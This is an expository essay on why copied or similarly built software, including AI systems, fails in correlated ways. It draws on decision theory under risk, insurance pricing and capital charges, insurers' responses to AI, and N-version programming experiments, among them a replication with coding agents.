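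The hospitals may not choose three versions even if they understand their own risk. When all 1,000 copies fail, a hospital waits ten days on average and loses 11 units. It also delays others in the queue, so it adds about 21 units to the total loss, including its own 11. With a 1% chance of failure, the hospital's use of the shared version adds 0.11 units to its own expected loss and 0.21 to the total. A hospital that estimates its own loss correctly therefore counts only about half of what it adds to the total, while one that uses the fixed loss of 1 unit counts less than a twentieth.

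Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, study the same conflict among banks. A bank makes itself safer by spreading its money over many assets, but if all banks spread their money the same way, they become more likely to fail together.

### A model of shared fertilizer advice

Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, assigns a quadratic loss to shared errors in farming. Each farm uses one machine-learning model to decide how much nitrogen, phosphate and potash to apply. A model's error has one part common to all the farms using it and another that varies from farm to farm. Each farm bears a private loss from its own error, and there is a further, collective loss that grows with the square of the average error over all farms.

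With thousands of farms, the separate errors almost vanish from the average because too much fertilizer on one farm offsets too little on another. Common errors do not cancel this way. If all models are equally accurate, the collective loss from common errors is proportional to the sum of the squares of the models' shares, a standard measure of market concentration called the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index. The index is 1 when every farm uses the same model and 1/D when D models have equal shares. The same 1/D appears in the hospital example, although two failures there never cancel each other.

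Diversity in this model costs accuracy instead of design work, because some farms have to use a less accurate model. Let e₁ and e₂ be the average squared errors of the best and second-best models, s the part of the squared error that is common to a model's users, and w the weight on the collective loss. If a small share x of farms moves from the best model to the second-best, the private loss rises by x(e₂ − e₁)/2. The collective loss falls from wse₁/2 to about wse₁(1 − x)²/2, a drop of roughly wse₁x. With many farms, the move therefore pays if

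w > (e₂ − e₁)/(2se₁).

Belgaid applied the model to five Moroccan cereal systems, using the measured accuracy of nine families of machine-learning models. For rainfed wheat, the second-best model had about twice the squared error of the best, so with s set at 0.25, the threshold for w was 2.08. For silage maize, the two best models were nearly equally accurate, and the threshold was only 0.35.

The main scenario sets w to 20 and allows average private error to rise by at most 10%. In that scenario, the best mix of the top three models reduced the total modeled loss by 11% to 42%, depending on the crop, with an average of 19%. Most of the mixes were lopsided, with about 92% of irrigated-wheat farms staying with the best model, compared with 57% for silage maize. Splitting farms equally among the three models also reduced the total loss for every crop, but raised private error by 23% to 99%.

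These savings depend on numbers that Belgaid chose rather than measured. With w = 20 and s = 0.25, the collective loss from using a single model is about five times the private loss, which strongly favors diversification. Without any collective loss, an equal split only increases the total loss. The accuracy figures measure how closely each model reproduced the recommendations of an existing advice service, not how well crops grew. The wheat models reproduced those recommendations almost perfectly, so the 11% saving for wheat is a reduction in a very small error.

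In Belgaid's results for correlated models, the savings fell to between 1% and 16% when the common errors of different models had a correlation of 0.5. They almost disappeared at 0.95 or more. A regulator who counted only how many farms used each model would see the same diversity in all these cases.

### Spread as a harm in itself

Repair queues and crowded hospitals make simultaneous failures more harmful. But even if every failure did the same harm, someone might dislike a 1% chance of 1,000 failures more than ten nearly certain ones. Thoma calls this pure risk aversion, as distinct from the ordinary kind, which expected utility theory can explain. In the ordinary kind, a person may prefer a sure £100 to an even chance of £300 because the first £100 is worth more to them than the next £200. Each additional life saved is worth as much as the first, yet Thoma expects many people to send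 a rescue team where it will certainly save one person rather than where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. She considers that choice neither irrational nor immoral.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarizes a theory that allows such preferences. Order the possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting at least uᵢ. Expected utility is the guaranteed minimum u₁ plus each further gain, uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁, multiplied by Pᵢ. Risk-weighted expected utility replaces Pᵢ with r(Pᵢ):

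REU = u₁ + Σ r(Pᵢ)(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summing from i = 2 to n.

The risk function r (not the correlation r used elsewhere) describes how much the person cares about gains that come only in the better cases. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as with r(p) = p², the person avoids risk.

Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of spectacular success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than the stable job. With r(p) = p² its value is

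1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10,

so a risk-avoidant person takes the stable job.

Buchak developed the theory in *Risk and Rationality*. According to a reviewer of the book, she faults expected utility for considering only local properties of a gamble. Under expected utility, a 50% chance of a million dollars adds the same amount to a gamble's value whatever else might happen. Buchak argues that this amount can depend on the gamble as a whole, including how widely its outcomes are spread.

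Suppose, then, that each failure in the running example causes a loss of exactly 1 unit. Using r(p) = p² means judging a gamble by the expected worse result of two independent tries. For 1,000 copies that fail together, the chance of disaster in at least one of two tries is 1.99%, so the risk counts as a loss of 19.9 instead of the average loss of 10. For 1,000 independent programs, it counts as about 11.8. Someone with this attitude to risk is right, by their own standards, to see a disadvantage in copying that the average leaves out.

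One version is still the better choice for this person. With three versions, a disaster would be smaller but nearly three times as likely, so the risk counts as 19.7, compared with 19.9 for one version. Adding design costs brings the totals to 29.9 for one version and 49.7 for three. An attitude that gives rare disasters much more weight can reverse the ranking. With r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), a 1% chance of losing everything counts as if it were 10%, and the totals are 110 for one version and about 94 for three. A general dislike of risk is therefore a weaker argument for several versions than a repair queue, which favored three without any special attitude to risk.

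Defenders of expected utility reply that their theory can capture the same preferences if the outcomes are described suitably. If a nationwide breakdown frightens people more than scattered failures do, that fear is a further harm and belongs in the loss. Buchak argues that her theory is not just expected utility with more complicated outcomes. She also denies that people who follow it will accept sure losses or pass up sure gains. Designers can leave that dispute open, but they should not count the same harm twice, once in a convex loss and again in the risk function.

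Thoma thinks pure risk aversion is reasonable for a single rescue team but unreasonably cautious for whoever programs a large number of them. If a program faces the rescue choice 100 times, always taking the sure option saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

Her calculation assumes that the 100 outcomes are independent, but with copies of one program they may not be. Suppose the even chance reflects doubt about whether the program's method of reaching the second accident works at all. If it works for one team, it works for every team, so always taking the gamble saves either 300 people or nobody. The designer then faces the same gamble as a single team, with a hundred times as many lives at stake.

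## Whether repetition, pooling or insurance averages the risk away

Thoma's rescue program saves more lives in the long run only if its 100 gambles are independent. Expected value is often defended on the grounds that good and bad luck cancel out over enough trials. For copied software, the trials could be the copies, the successive releases of the program, or the people who share the cost when it fails.

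### Averaging over copies

Let σ² be the variance of the loss in one deployment and r the correlation between any two. Dividing the total loss by N divides its variance by N², so the design-effect formula gives

variance of the average loss = σ²[1 + (N − 1)r]/N = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/N.

The second term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the first does not depend on N. The variance of the average loss per copy therefore approaches rσ², and adding copies cannot bring it any lower. For the running example, with a 1% chance of failure, the standard deviation of the share of deployments that fail is as follows, in percentage points:

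| Deployments | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 9.9 |

At r = 0.1, the first hundred deployments provide nearly all the benefit of averaging, and the remaining spread is still three times the average.

The law of large numbers holds for copies, but the average settles at q, the failure rate of the program the designers actually produced, instead of p, the rate they expected. In the earlier example of a program that may fail on 10% of inputs, the average settles at either 10% or zero, not at the expected 1%. Running more copies gives a more precise estimate of q but does not lower it. The floor rσ² is the variance of q.

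### Averaging over releases

Averaging over time can work where averaging over copies fails, because each newly designed version is a new draw of q, but it is slow. Suppose all copies of each release have a 1% chance of failing together. The standard deviation of the average failure rate falls to a tenth of its expected value only after 9,900 independent releases, which would take 825 years at one a month. A thousand independent programs, each with a new release every month, would reach that level in ten months.

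Most releases keep much of the old code, so their risks are not independent. If only every tenth release replaces the relevant code, 100 releases average out the risk no better than ten independent ones. Engineers usually repair faults that have caused trouble, so the faults that persist across releases tend to be ones nobody has noticed.

The operator must also stay solvent long enough for the average to matter. Suppose an operator has reserves of 200 units, earns 12 units each period, and pays 1 unit for each failure. If it expects ten failures a period, it gains 2 units a period on average. If it runs 1,000 independent programs, it has practically no chance of ever exhausting its reserves. If it runs 1,000 copies that all fail together, a failure costs 1,000 units, which the operator cannot pay until the 67th period. It has about a 48% chance of going bankrupt before then. Both operators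 have the same expected gain while they stay in business, but a bankrupt operator cannot recover its losses in later periods.

### A hundred tosses of a coin

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a lunch colleague a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused one toss but offered to take a hundred. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, quotes him as saying that he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but that over a hundred tosses the law of large numbers would make it "a darn good bet". He would gain $5,000 on average over a hundred tosses, and would lose money only if he won 33 or fewer, a chance of about 1 in 2,300.

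Samuelson called this the fallacy of large numbers. If the colleague would refuse a single toss however much he had won or lost, he should refuse the hundredth toss. The 99th then becomes the last, so he should refuse that too, and so on back to the first. In a footnote, Samuelson allowed that a long series could be worth accepting if the colleague would take a single toss once he was richer.

In 1999, Stephen Ross worked out when a person who refuses one favorable bet will accept a large enough number of them. As Whelan reports it, this happens if losses can reduce the person's utility by only a limited amount while winnings can increase it without limit. Many standard utility functions do not meet these conditions. Under one that Whelan uses, a person must have at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's tosses and $1,103 to accept eleven. Whelan concludes that increasing the number of bets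 often makes the offer less attractive. But he considers only bets that cannot bankrupt the player. Eleven straight losses cost $1,100, so at these stakes the person accepts eleven tosses almost as soon as they can afford to lose them all.

Samuelson, Ross and Whelan all assume that the tosses are independent. If all hundred bets depend on a single toss, the colleague has an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000, and the law of large numbers does not protect him.

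A hidden bias can spoil the offer even if he gets a hundred separate tosses. Suppose he thinks the coin is equally likely to land on his side 30% or 70% of the time. He still has an even chance of winning a single toss, and a hundred tosses still gain him $5,000 on average. But his chance of losing money over the hundred is now about 39%, because he will probably lose if the coin is biased against him. A designer who copies a program without knowing q is in the same position.

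### Whether a cautious person should ignore risk in the long run

Thoma (2019) and Zhao (2021) used long-run averages to argue against the kind of risk aversion that Buchak defends. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, restates the argument in a general form. It assumes that people face many similar risky choices with independent outcomes, and that they should decide which series of choices is best overall and then stick to it, a rule known as resolute choice. Over a long enough series, the total will almost certainly be close to its expected value. Even a cautious person should therefore choose the option with the higher expected value each time, so a theory that permits risk aversion ends up recommending the same choices as one that forbids it.

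Wilkinson replies that "long enough" can be very long. In his example, the choice is between a $50 donation that is certain to cure one person of blindness and one that has a 1% chance of curing 101. Someone whose utility is the square root of the number cured prefers the sure cure unless the choice comes up more than 2,540 times. With logarithmic utility, it takes 5,060 repetitions.

Wilkinson's figure for Buchak's theory seems to be a slip, and correcting it strengthens his case. He writes that a person with the risk function p² needs only 11 repetitions to prefer the gamble. That function values a gamble at the average of the worse result from two independent tries. For 11 gambles taken together, this is about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 for the sure option. The gamble overtakes the sure option only after about 320,000 repetitions, because its average advantage is only 1%.

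Wilkinson accepts that the theories do converge in many cases. He proves that under Buchak's theory, with a continuous risk function, the option with the higher expected value wins if the series is long enough. His matching theorem for expected utility covers people whose aversion to a given risk steadily falls, or steadily rises, as they gain more. This is too broad. Consider the utility function

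u(v) = −exp(−0.01v) − exp(−0.02v).

A person with this function becomes less averse to risk as v grows. But each of Samuelson's tosses multiplies the expected size of the first negative term by about 1.4 and the second by about 3.7, so the person would refuse the tosses however many were offered. Decreasing risk aversion is therefore not enough to make someone accept a long series of tosses without some condition like Ross's.

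Wilkinson stresses exceptions for rare decisions with very high stakes, such as whether to start a war. The stakes of one such choice can be large enough for a cautious person to depart from expected value, however many ordinary gambles lie ahead. Putting one program into a million hospitals or cars is more like one of these rare decisions than a million small ones.

If the copies all succeed or fail together, running N copies multiplies every outcome, and therefore the risk-weighted value, by N. A person with Buchak's kind of risk aversion who would turn down one copy should therefore also turn down a million.

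### Dividing one loss among many people

Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970, in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*, that a government can all but ignore the risk of a public project if it divides the gains and losses among enough taxpayers. A person will pay roughly ½A times the variance of a small risk to be rid of it, where A measures how averse to risk they are. If n people share a loss with variance σ² equally, each bears a variance of σ²/n². Together they would pay

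n · ½A · σ²/n² = Aσ²/2n,

which approaches zero as n grows.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a software failure that costs $1 billion, so the expected loss is $10 million. If a hundred million people share the cost equally, each loses $10 when the failure happens. With A = 0.00004 per dollar, which is moderate risk aversion for someone with an income of $50,000, they would together pay only about $2,000 beyond the expected loss to remove the uncertainty.

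The result depends on the loss being unrelated to people's other income. Let c be the covariance between the shared loss and each person's other losses. Sharing the bill then adds 2c/n + σ²/n² to the variance of each person's total losses, and the group would pay

Ac + Aσ²/2n.

The first term does not shrink as more people join. If the failure that causes the $1 billion bill also stops enough businesses to cut everyone's income by 10%, the charge rises from about $2,000 to about $2 million, or 20% of the expected loss, however many people share the bill. This charge does not include the lost income itself.

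Arrow and Lind divide a loss of fixed size among many people. When the users of a program agree to share their losses, the total possible loss grows with the pool, because each new member brings another copy that can fail. Each member bears the average loss per copy. If σ² is the variance of one copy's loss and r is the correlation between the losses of any two copies, the variance of that average stays above rσ² however large the pool becomes.

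### What an insurer has to charge

An insurer's premium must cover expected claims, administration, and a return for the investors who provide the capital to pay claims in a bad year. That capital has a cost even in years without claims, because the insurer can't use all of it elsewhere.

Suppose each of the 1,000 deployments in the running example has a policy that pays $100,000 if the program fails during the year. The expected claim is $1,000 per policy. Let the insurer hold enough capital, beyond the expected claims, to pay the average total of the worst 1% of years. Investors want 8% a year more for this capital than they could get from safe assets (an assumed figure). Leaving out administration, the premium per policy is

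expected claim + 0.08 × (average claim in the worst 1% of years − expected claim).

| How failures occur | Premium with 1,000 policies | Premium with 100,000 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $1,070 | $1,010 |
| 10% chance of a fault that hits 10% of inputs | $1,860 | $1,730 |
| All together | $8,920 | $8,920 |

If failures are independent, about 19 of the 1,000 policies lead to claims in the worst 1% of years, so the insurer needs little capital beyond the amount that covers the ten claims it expects. With the possible fault, about 117 policies lead to claims in such years. If all the copies fail together, all 1,000 do, and the insurer needs $99 million in capital to back policies with expected claims of $1 million.

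In a large pool, the standard deviation of the average claim is close to σ√r, where σ is the standard deviation of a single claim and r is the correlation between claims. If the insurer sets its capital at a fixed multiple of the average claim's standard deviation, the charge per policy grows with the square root of the correlation. Having a hundred times more customers therefore almost eliminates the charge when failures are independent, but leaves most or all of it in place when the customers share a program.

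The 8% depends on who provides the capital. Investors who hold thousands of other assets might accept less for a risk unrelated to the rest of the economy, by the reasoning Arrow and Lind applied to taxpayers. They would want more if the software failure was likely to lower the value of their other investments too.

### A charge for each copy's part in the worst years

A designer can add the insurer's capital charge to the amortized account even without buying insurance. In the worst 1% of years, the average total loss is the sum of each deployment's average loss in those same years. Each copy's contribution is therefore its own average loss in the years when the whole population does worst. Write T for the average total loss in those years, E for the expected total loss in any year, and h for the yearly cost of capital. For a program in use for one year,

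value per deployment = v − C/N − h(T − E)/N.

The average value v already includes the expected loss, so the last term charges only for the excess.

The first example of a design cost had C = $5 million and v = $8,000, which gave a gain of $3,000 per deployment with 1,000 deployments and $7,950 with 100,000. With the same insured loss of $100,000 per failure and h = 8%, these gains become:

| How copies fail | Gain with 1,000 deployments | Gain with 100,000 deployments |
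|---|---|---|
| Independently | $2,930 | $7,940 |
| 10% chance of a fault that hits 10% of inputs | $2,140 | $7,220 |
| All together | −$4,920 | $30 |

Copying can reduce the design cost per deployment to almost nothing, but not the charge for shared failure. At the larger scale, a moderate shared risk takes away only about a tenth of the gain, so copying is still well worth it. If every copy fails together, the charge takes away nearly the whole gain.

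A second version that served half the deployments and failed independently of the first would halve the largest charge in the table, from $7,920 to $3,960 per deployment. With 1,000 deployments, designing the second version would add $5,000 to the cost of each, so the saving alone wouldn't justify it, but with 100,000 deployments it would add only $50 to each.

The charge is appropriate when someone has to keep money ready for a bad year, or would go bankrupt without it. A government that could easily pay the whole loss might set h close to zero. It would still need to count the extra harm of simultaneous failures in v, because that harm is part of the expected loss rather than a cost of holding capital.

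### How insurers have responded to AI

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were among the insurers asking US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some of their policies. Allen (2026) proposes four policy measures to build a market for AI insurance in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

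Not all insurers are retreating. According to an August 2026 Reuters report summarized in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. How much cover a customer keeps depends on the new wording.

In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, an October 2025 report from the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. They judged that losses from it are more correlated than usual, can spread quickly between customers, and may affect several kinds of policy at once. Insurers might therefore raise premiums and hesitate to offer high coverage limits.

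Jia and colleagues also surveyed 600 people involved in buying insurance for companies in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for cover against generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% on top of their company's current insurance costs to get it, though Jia and colleagues call for caution in interpreting that increase. The survey doesn't show that customers would pay several times their expected loss, as they would have to in the running example if all copies failed together. Companies that had already suffered severe AI failures were keener to buy, which makes the pool riskier and pushes the price up further.

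*The AI resilience challenge*, published by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen on 23 November 2026, distinguishes two ways for losses to spread, according to Cueto. Concentration means that many companies depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation, in the report's narrower sense, means that systems that seem separate fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) also emphasizes weaknesses shared by systems that seem independent.

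An insurer can look for concentration by asking customers which suppliers they use, and which suppliers those suppliers use. Correlation between different products is harder to find. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that two companies might buy AI systems from unrelated vendors and make the same bad decisions while both systems are running normally. An insurer that counted the two as independent would hold too little capital.

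The report sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. The first covers limited, understandable losses, which existing insurance can in principle cover. The second covers risks with a clear cause that can hit many companies at once, and a known dependence on one copied program would belong here. The third covers errors that are hard to understand or to assign to anyone, and the fourth covers systemic risks whose causes and size nobody can determine in advance. Zurich recommends that companies map their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they can override an AI system or switch to an alternative.

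The evidence behind these warnings is mostly expert opinion. The Zurich study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and Business Quarter notes that the study did not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. The insurance broker Aon has also warned that AI failures could cause insurers systemic losses (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) points to the growing reliance on a small number of cloud and AI providers. Asia Insurance Review reported that the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla called loss histories and other usual tools "unreliable indicators" of systemic AI risk.

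All of these companies have a commercial interest in the subject, because fear of AI failures helps them sell cover and advice and justify higher premiums. Exclusions are somewhat better evidence than warnings, because an insurer that refuses a risk also gives up the premium. But it may refuse for reasons other than correlation. Jia and colleagues list several, including a lack of past data, unsettled law, and the difficulty of checking how carefully a customer uses AI. An insurer that cannot estimate p may refuse cover even if r is zero.

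For especially large losses, the Zurich report suggests that governments and insurers may have to share the cost, as they do in some schemes for natural catastrophes and terrorism. A government can spread a loss over more people than any insurer can. By Arrow and Lind's condition, this works well if the failure ruins a few hundred companies without affecting the rest of the economy, but much less well if it also cuts the incomes of the taxpayers who pay for it.

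## Whether separately written programs fail separately

In the example of hospitals queuing for repairs, three versions were the cheapest choice, but that calculation assumed that separately written versions fail independently. In the 1970s, some software engineers began to propose running several versions of a critical program side by side, hoping for similar independence. Researchers have since had students, professional programmers and AI coding agents write many versions of the same program, and have counted how often the versions fail together.

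### Voting among versions

Engineers often protect a critical computer against breakdowns by installing three identical ones and using the answer that at least two of them give. Like the spare unit on Ariane 5, the identical computers don't protect against a design fault. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming to address this problem. Several teams each write a program to the same specification without discussing the work with the other teams. Every version then runs on every input, and the system uses the majority answer.

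If each of three versions fails on a share p of inputs, independently of the others, the majority fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

The first term on the left covers the three ways exactly two versions can fail, and the second covers all three failing. With p = 1%, the result is about 0.03%, or one thirty-fourth of a single version's failure rate. Some enthusiasts concluded that the individual versions need not be very good, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail from hobbyists.

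Two versions can be enough if the system can stop safely. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps. If they kept disagreeing, the system disconnected, because the crew could land without it. Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. Airbus kept using different versions in later aircraft. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against doing so for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch mistakes in the requirements.

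### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports an experiment that tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The decision depends on 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of radar echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to the students.

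Each student worked alone in Pascal, with 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that real use would take about 20 years to produce a million inputs this unusual.

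The programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and even the worst was right on 99%. But on 1,255 tests at least two versions failed:

| Versions failing on the same test | Tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one version would have failed on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*. The actual number was 100.5 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

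The figure of 100.5 standard deviations measures how certain the correlation is, not how strong it is. The published counts imply that when one randomly chosen version failed on a test, another had about a 1.8% chance of failing too. That is 26 times the average failure rate of 0.07%, but the correlation coefficient is only about 0.02. Some pairs were much more strongly correlated. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and version 20, written in California, failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

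Several students made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but these students forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times as a result and another only 37 times, because they used the angle differently. The first program failed every time the second did.

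Programs that share a mistake do not always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight tests.

Voting still helped a great deal. The average group of three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the group figure would have been about 0.0001%. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

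### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism of the Knight and Leveson experiment came from Avižienis and his former students. Knight and Leveson answered it point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avižienis had written that the results measured only "the quality of their casual programming process". The critics complained that students had worked alone on a small class project, without proper development rules, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for software on which lives depend. They preferred a flight-control study at their own university, UCLA, where teams wrote six versions in six languages. The 82 faults removed before acceptance in that study included only one identical pair.

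Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The flight-control study counted identical faults but did not measure whether failures coincided, and two programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input. That study's specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. The two groups of students in Knight and Leveson's experiment were isolated from each other by 3,000 miles, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both groups. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student who had none.

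The strongest part of the reply is a repeat of the experiment, in which a NASA-led team that included the critic John Kelly tested 20 versions developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

The critics had stronger evidence for their argument that the way programmers work makes a difference. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) compared the experiments of the period and found that many shared faults came from gaps and ambiguities in specifications. In the NASA experiment, the average group of three versions was only four times as reliable as a single version. In a later flight-control experiment with tighter procedures and fewer shared faults, it was about 13 times as reliable. After a second round of acceptance tests, 11 of the 12 versions in that experiment had no known faults, so there was very little left for voting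 to correct.

Bishop also calculated how the benefit of voting depends on the chance that a version is free of faults. If that chance is 50%, a majority of three is no more likely to be fault-free than a single version. At 90%, the chance of a faulty majority is 2.8%, compared with 10% for one version. Voting therefore helps most when the programs are already good, the opposite of what advocates of mail-order software had hoped.

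### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained why keeping teams apart doesn't make their programs fail independently. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. θ is near zero for an easy input and 0.5 for an input that half of all programmers would get wrong.

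For any particular input x, two versions from teams that worked independently both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that users might supply gives

chance that both fail = average of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the result if the versions failed independently. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. If one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

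Suppose that each separately written version has a 50% chance of failing on any input in a certain 1% of inputs, and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually fail together on 1% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%, or 100 times as often. The correlation between their failures is about 0.5, even though the teams never spoke to each other.

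The same mathematics applies to copies of one program, but there the correlation comes from uncertainty about the program's quality instead of from some inputs being harder than others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that the choice of program and the choice of input have exactly symmetrical roles.

A majority vote does not help on the inputs in the example with θ = 0.5. The majority of three versions is wrong half the time, the same as a single version, and adding more versions does not change this. If θ were 0.6 on the hard inputs, the chance of a wrong answer would rise from 60% with one version to about 65% with three, and would keep rising with more. Voting helps where θ is below 0.5, but the failure rate falls more slowly as versions are added than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt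 and Lee's examples, versions fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail. Five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but 17 are needed when the model accounts for some inputs being harder than others.

Besides hard inputs, the structure of a task can make versions fail together. Bishop describes how it can hide errors and then reveal them in several versions at once. Suppose an alarm sounds if any one of several conditions is true. A mistake about one condition affects the alarm only if all the others are false. If the others are false on 1% of inputs, and two versions independently misjudge the remaining condition on 10% of inputs, each version fails on 0.1% of inputs. They fail together on 0.01%, again 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. The missile task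 contains many conditions joined in this way, and Bishop thinks it may be close to the worst case for this effect.

### Different methods for different versions

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller let each team have its own method, such as a different programming language or way of testing, so that the inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for another. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure chances under methods A and B, then

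chance that both fail = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Programs written by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose 1% of inputs involve unusual dates and another 1% involve very small doses. Each program written by method A has a 50% chance of mishandling any given unusual date and never mishandles the doses, and method B does the reverse. Every version fails on an average of 0.5% of inputs. Two versions written by method A fail together on an average of 0.25% of inputs, but a version written by A and one written by B never fail together. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs.

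Negative correlation between the failures of separately written programs is rare. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data, and found a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. Bishop found a more natural example among early versions of a program to shut down a nuclear reactor. One program's faulty value was always 1 and the other's always 0, so the two could not both be wrong at once.

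Using two methods can be worthwhile even when the covariance is positive. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, so the probability that both versions in a mixed pair fail is at most the average of the probabilities for an A pair and a B pair. If an A pair and a B pair are expected to be equally reliable, a mixed pair should therefore be at least as reliable as either. If method B is much worse than method A, two versions made by method A may be the better choice.

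This argument applies to systems that work as long as one version does, but it can fail for systems that take a majority vote. Suppose there are three kinds of hard input, each making up 1% of all inputs. Versions written using method A always fail on the first and second kinds, those using B on the second and third, and those using C on the first and third. Each version fails on 2% of inputs, but two of the three are wrong on every hard input, so a vote among one version from each method fails on 3%, compared with 2% for a vote among three versions written using A.

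### The experiment repeated with coding agents

AI models have made extra versions much cheaper to write. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the missile experiment with 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Each combination was used to produce one program from the original specification. Twelve did not deliver a usable program, five delivered one that crashed, and four delivered one that gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. The other 48 programs went on to a million random tests.

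| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per voting group of three | about 40 | 131 |

The number of joint failures was 29 standard deviations above what independence predicts. The agents' programs were better than the students' on average, but groups of three agents' programs did worse than groups of three students' programs. This suggests that the agents' mistakes were more alike, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different random inputs.

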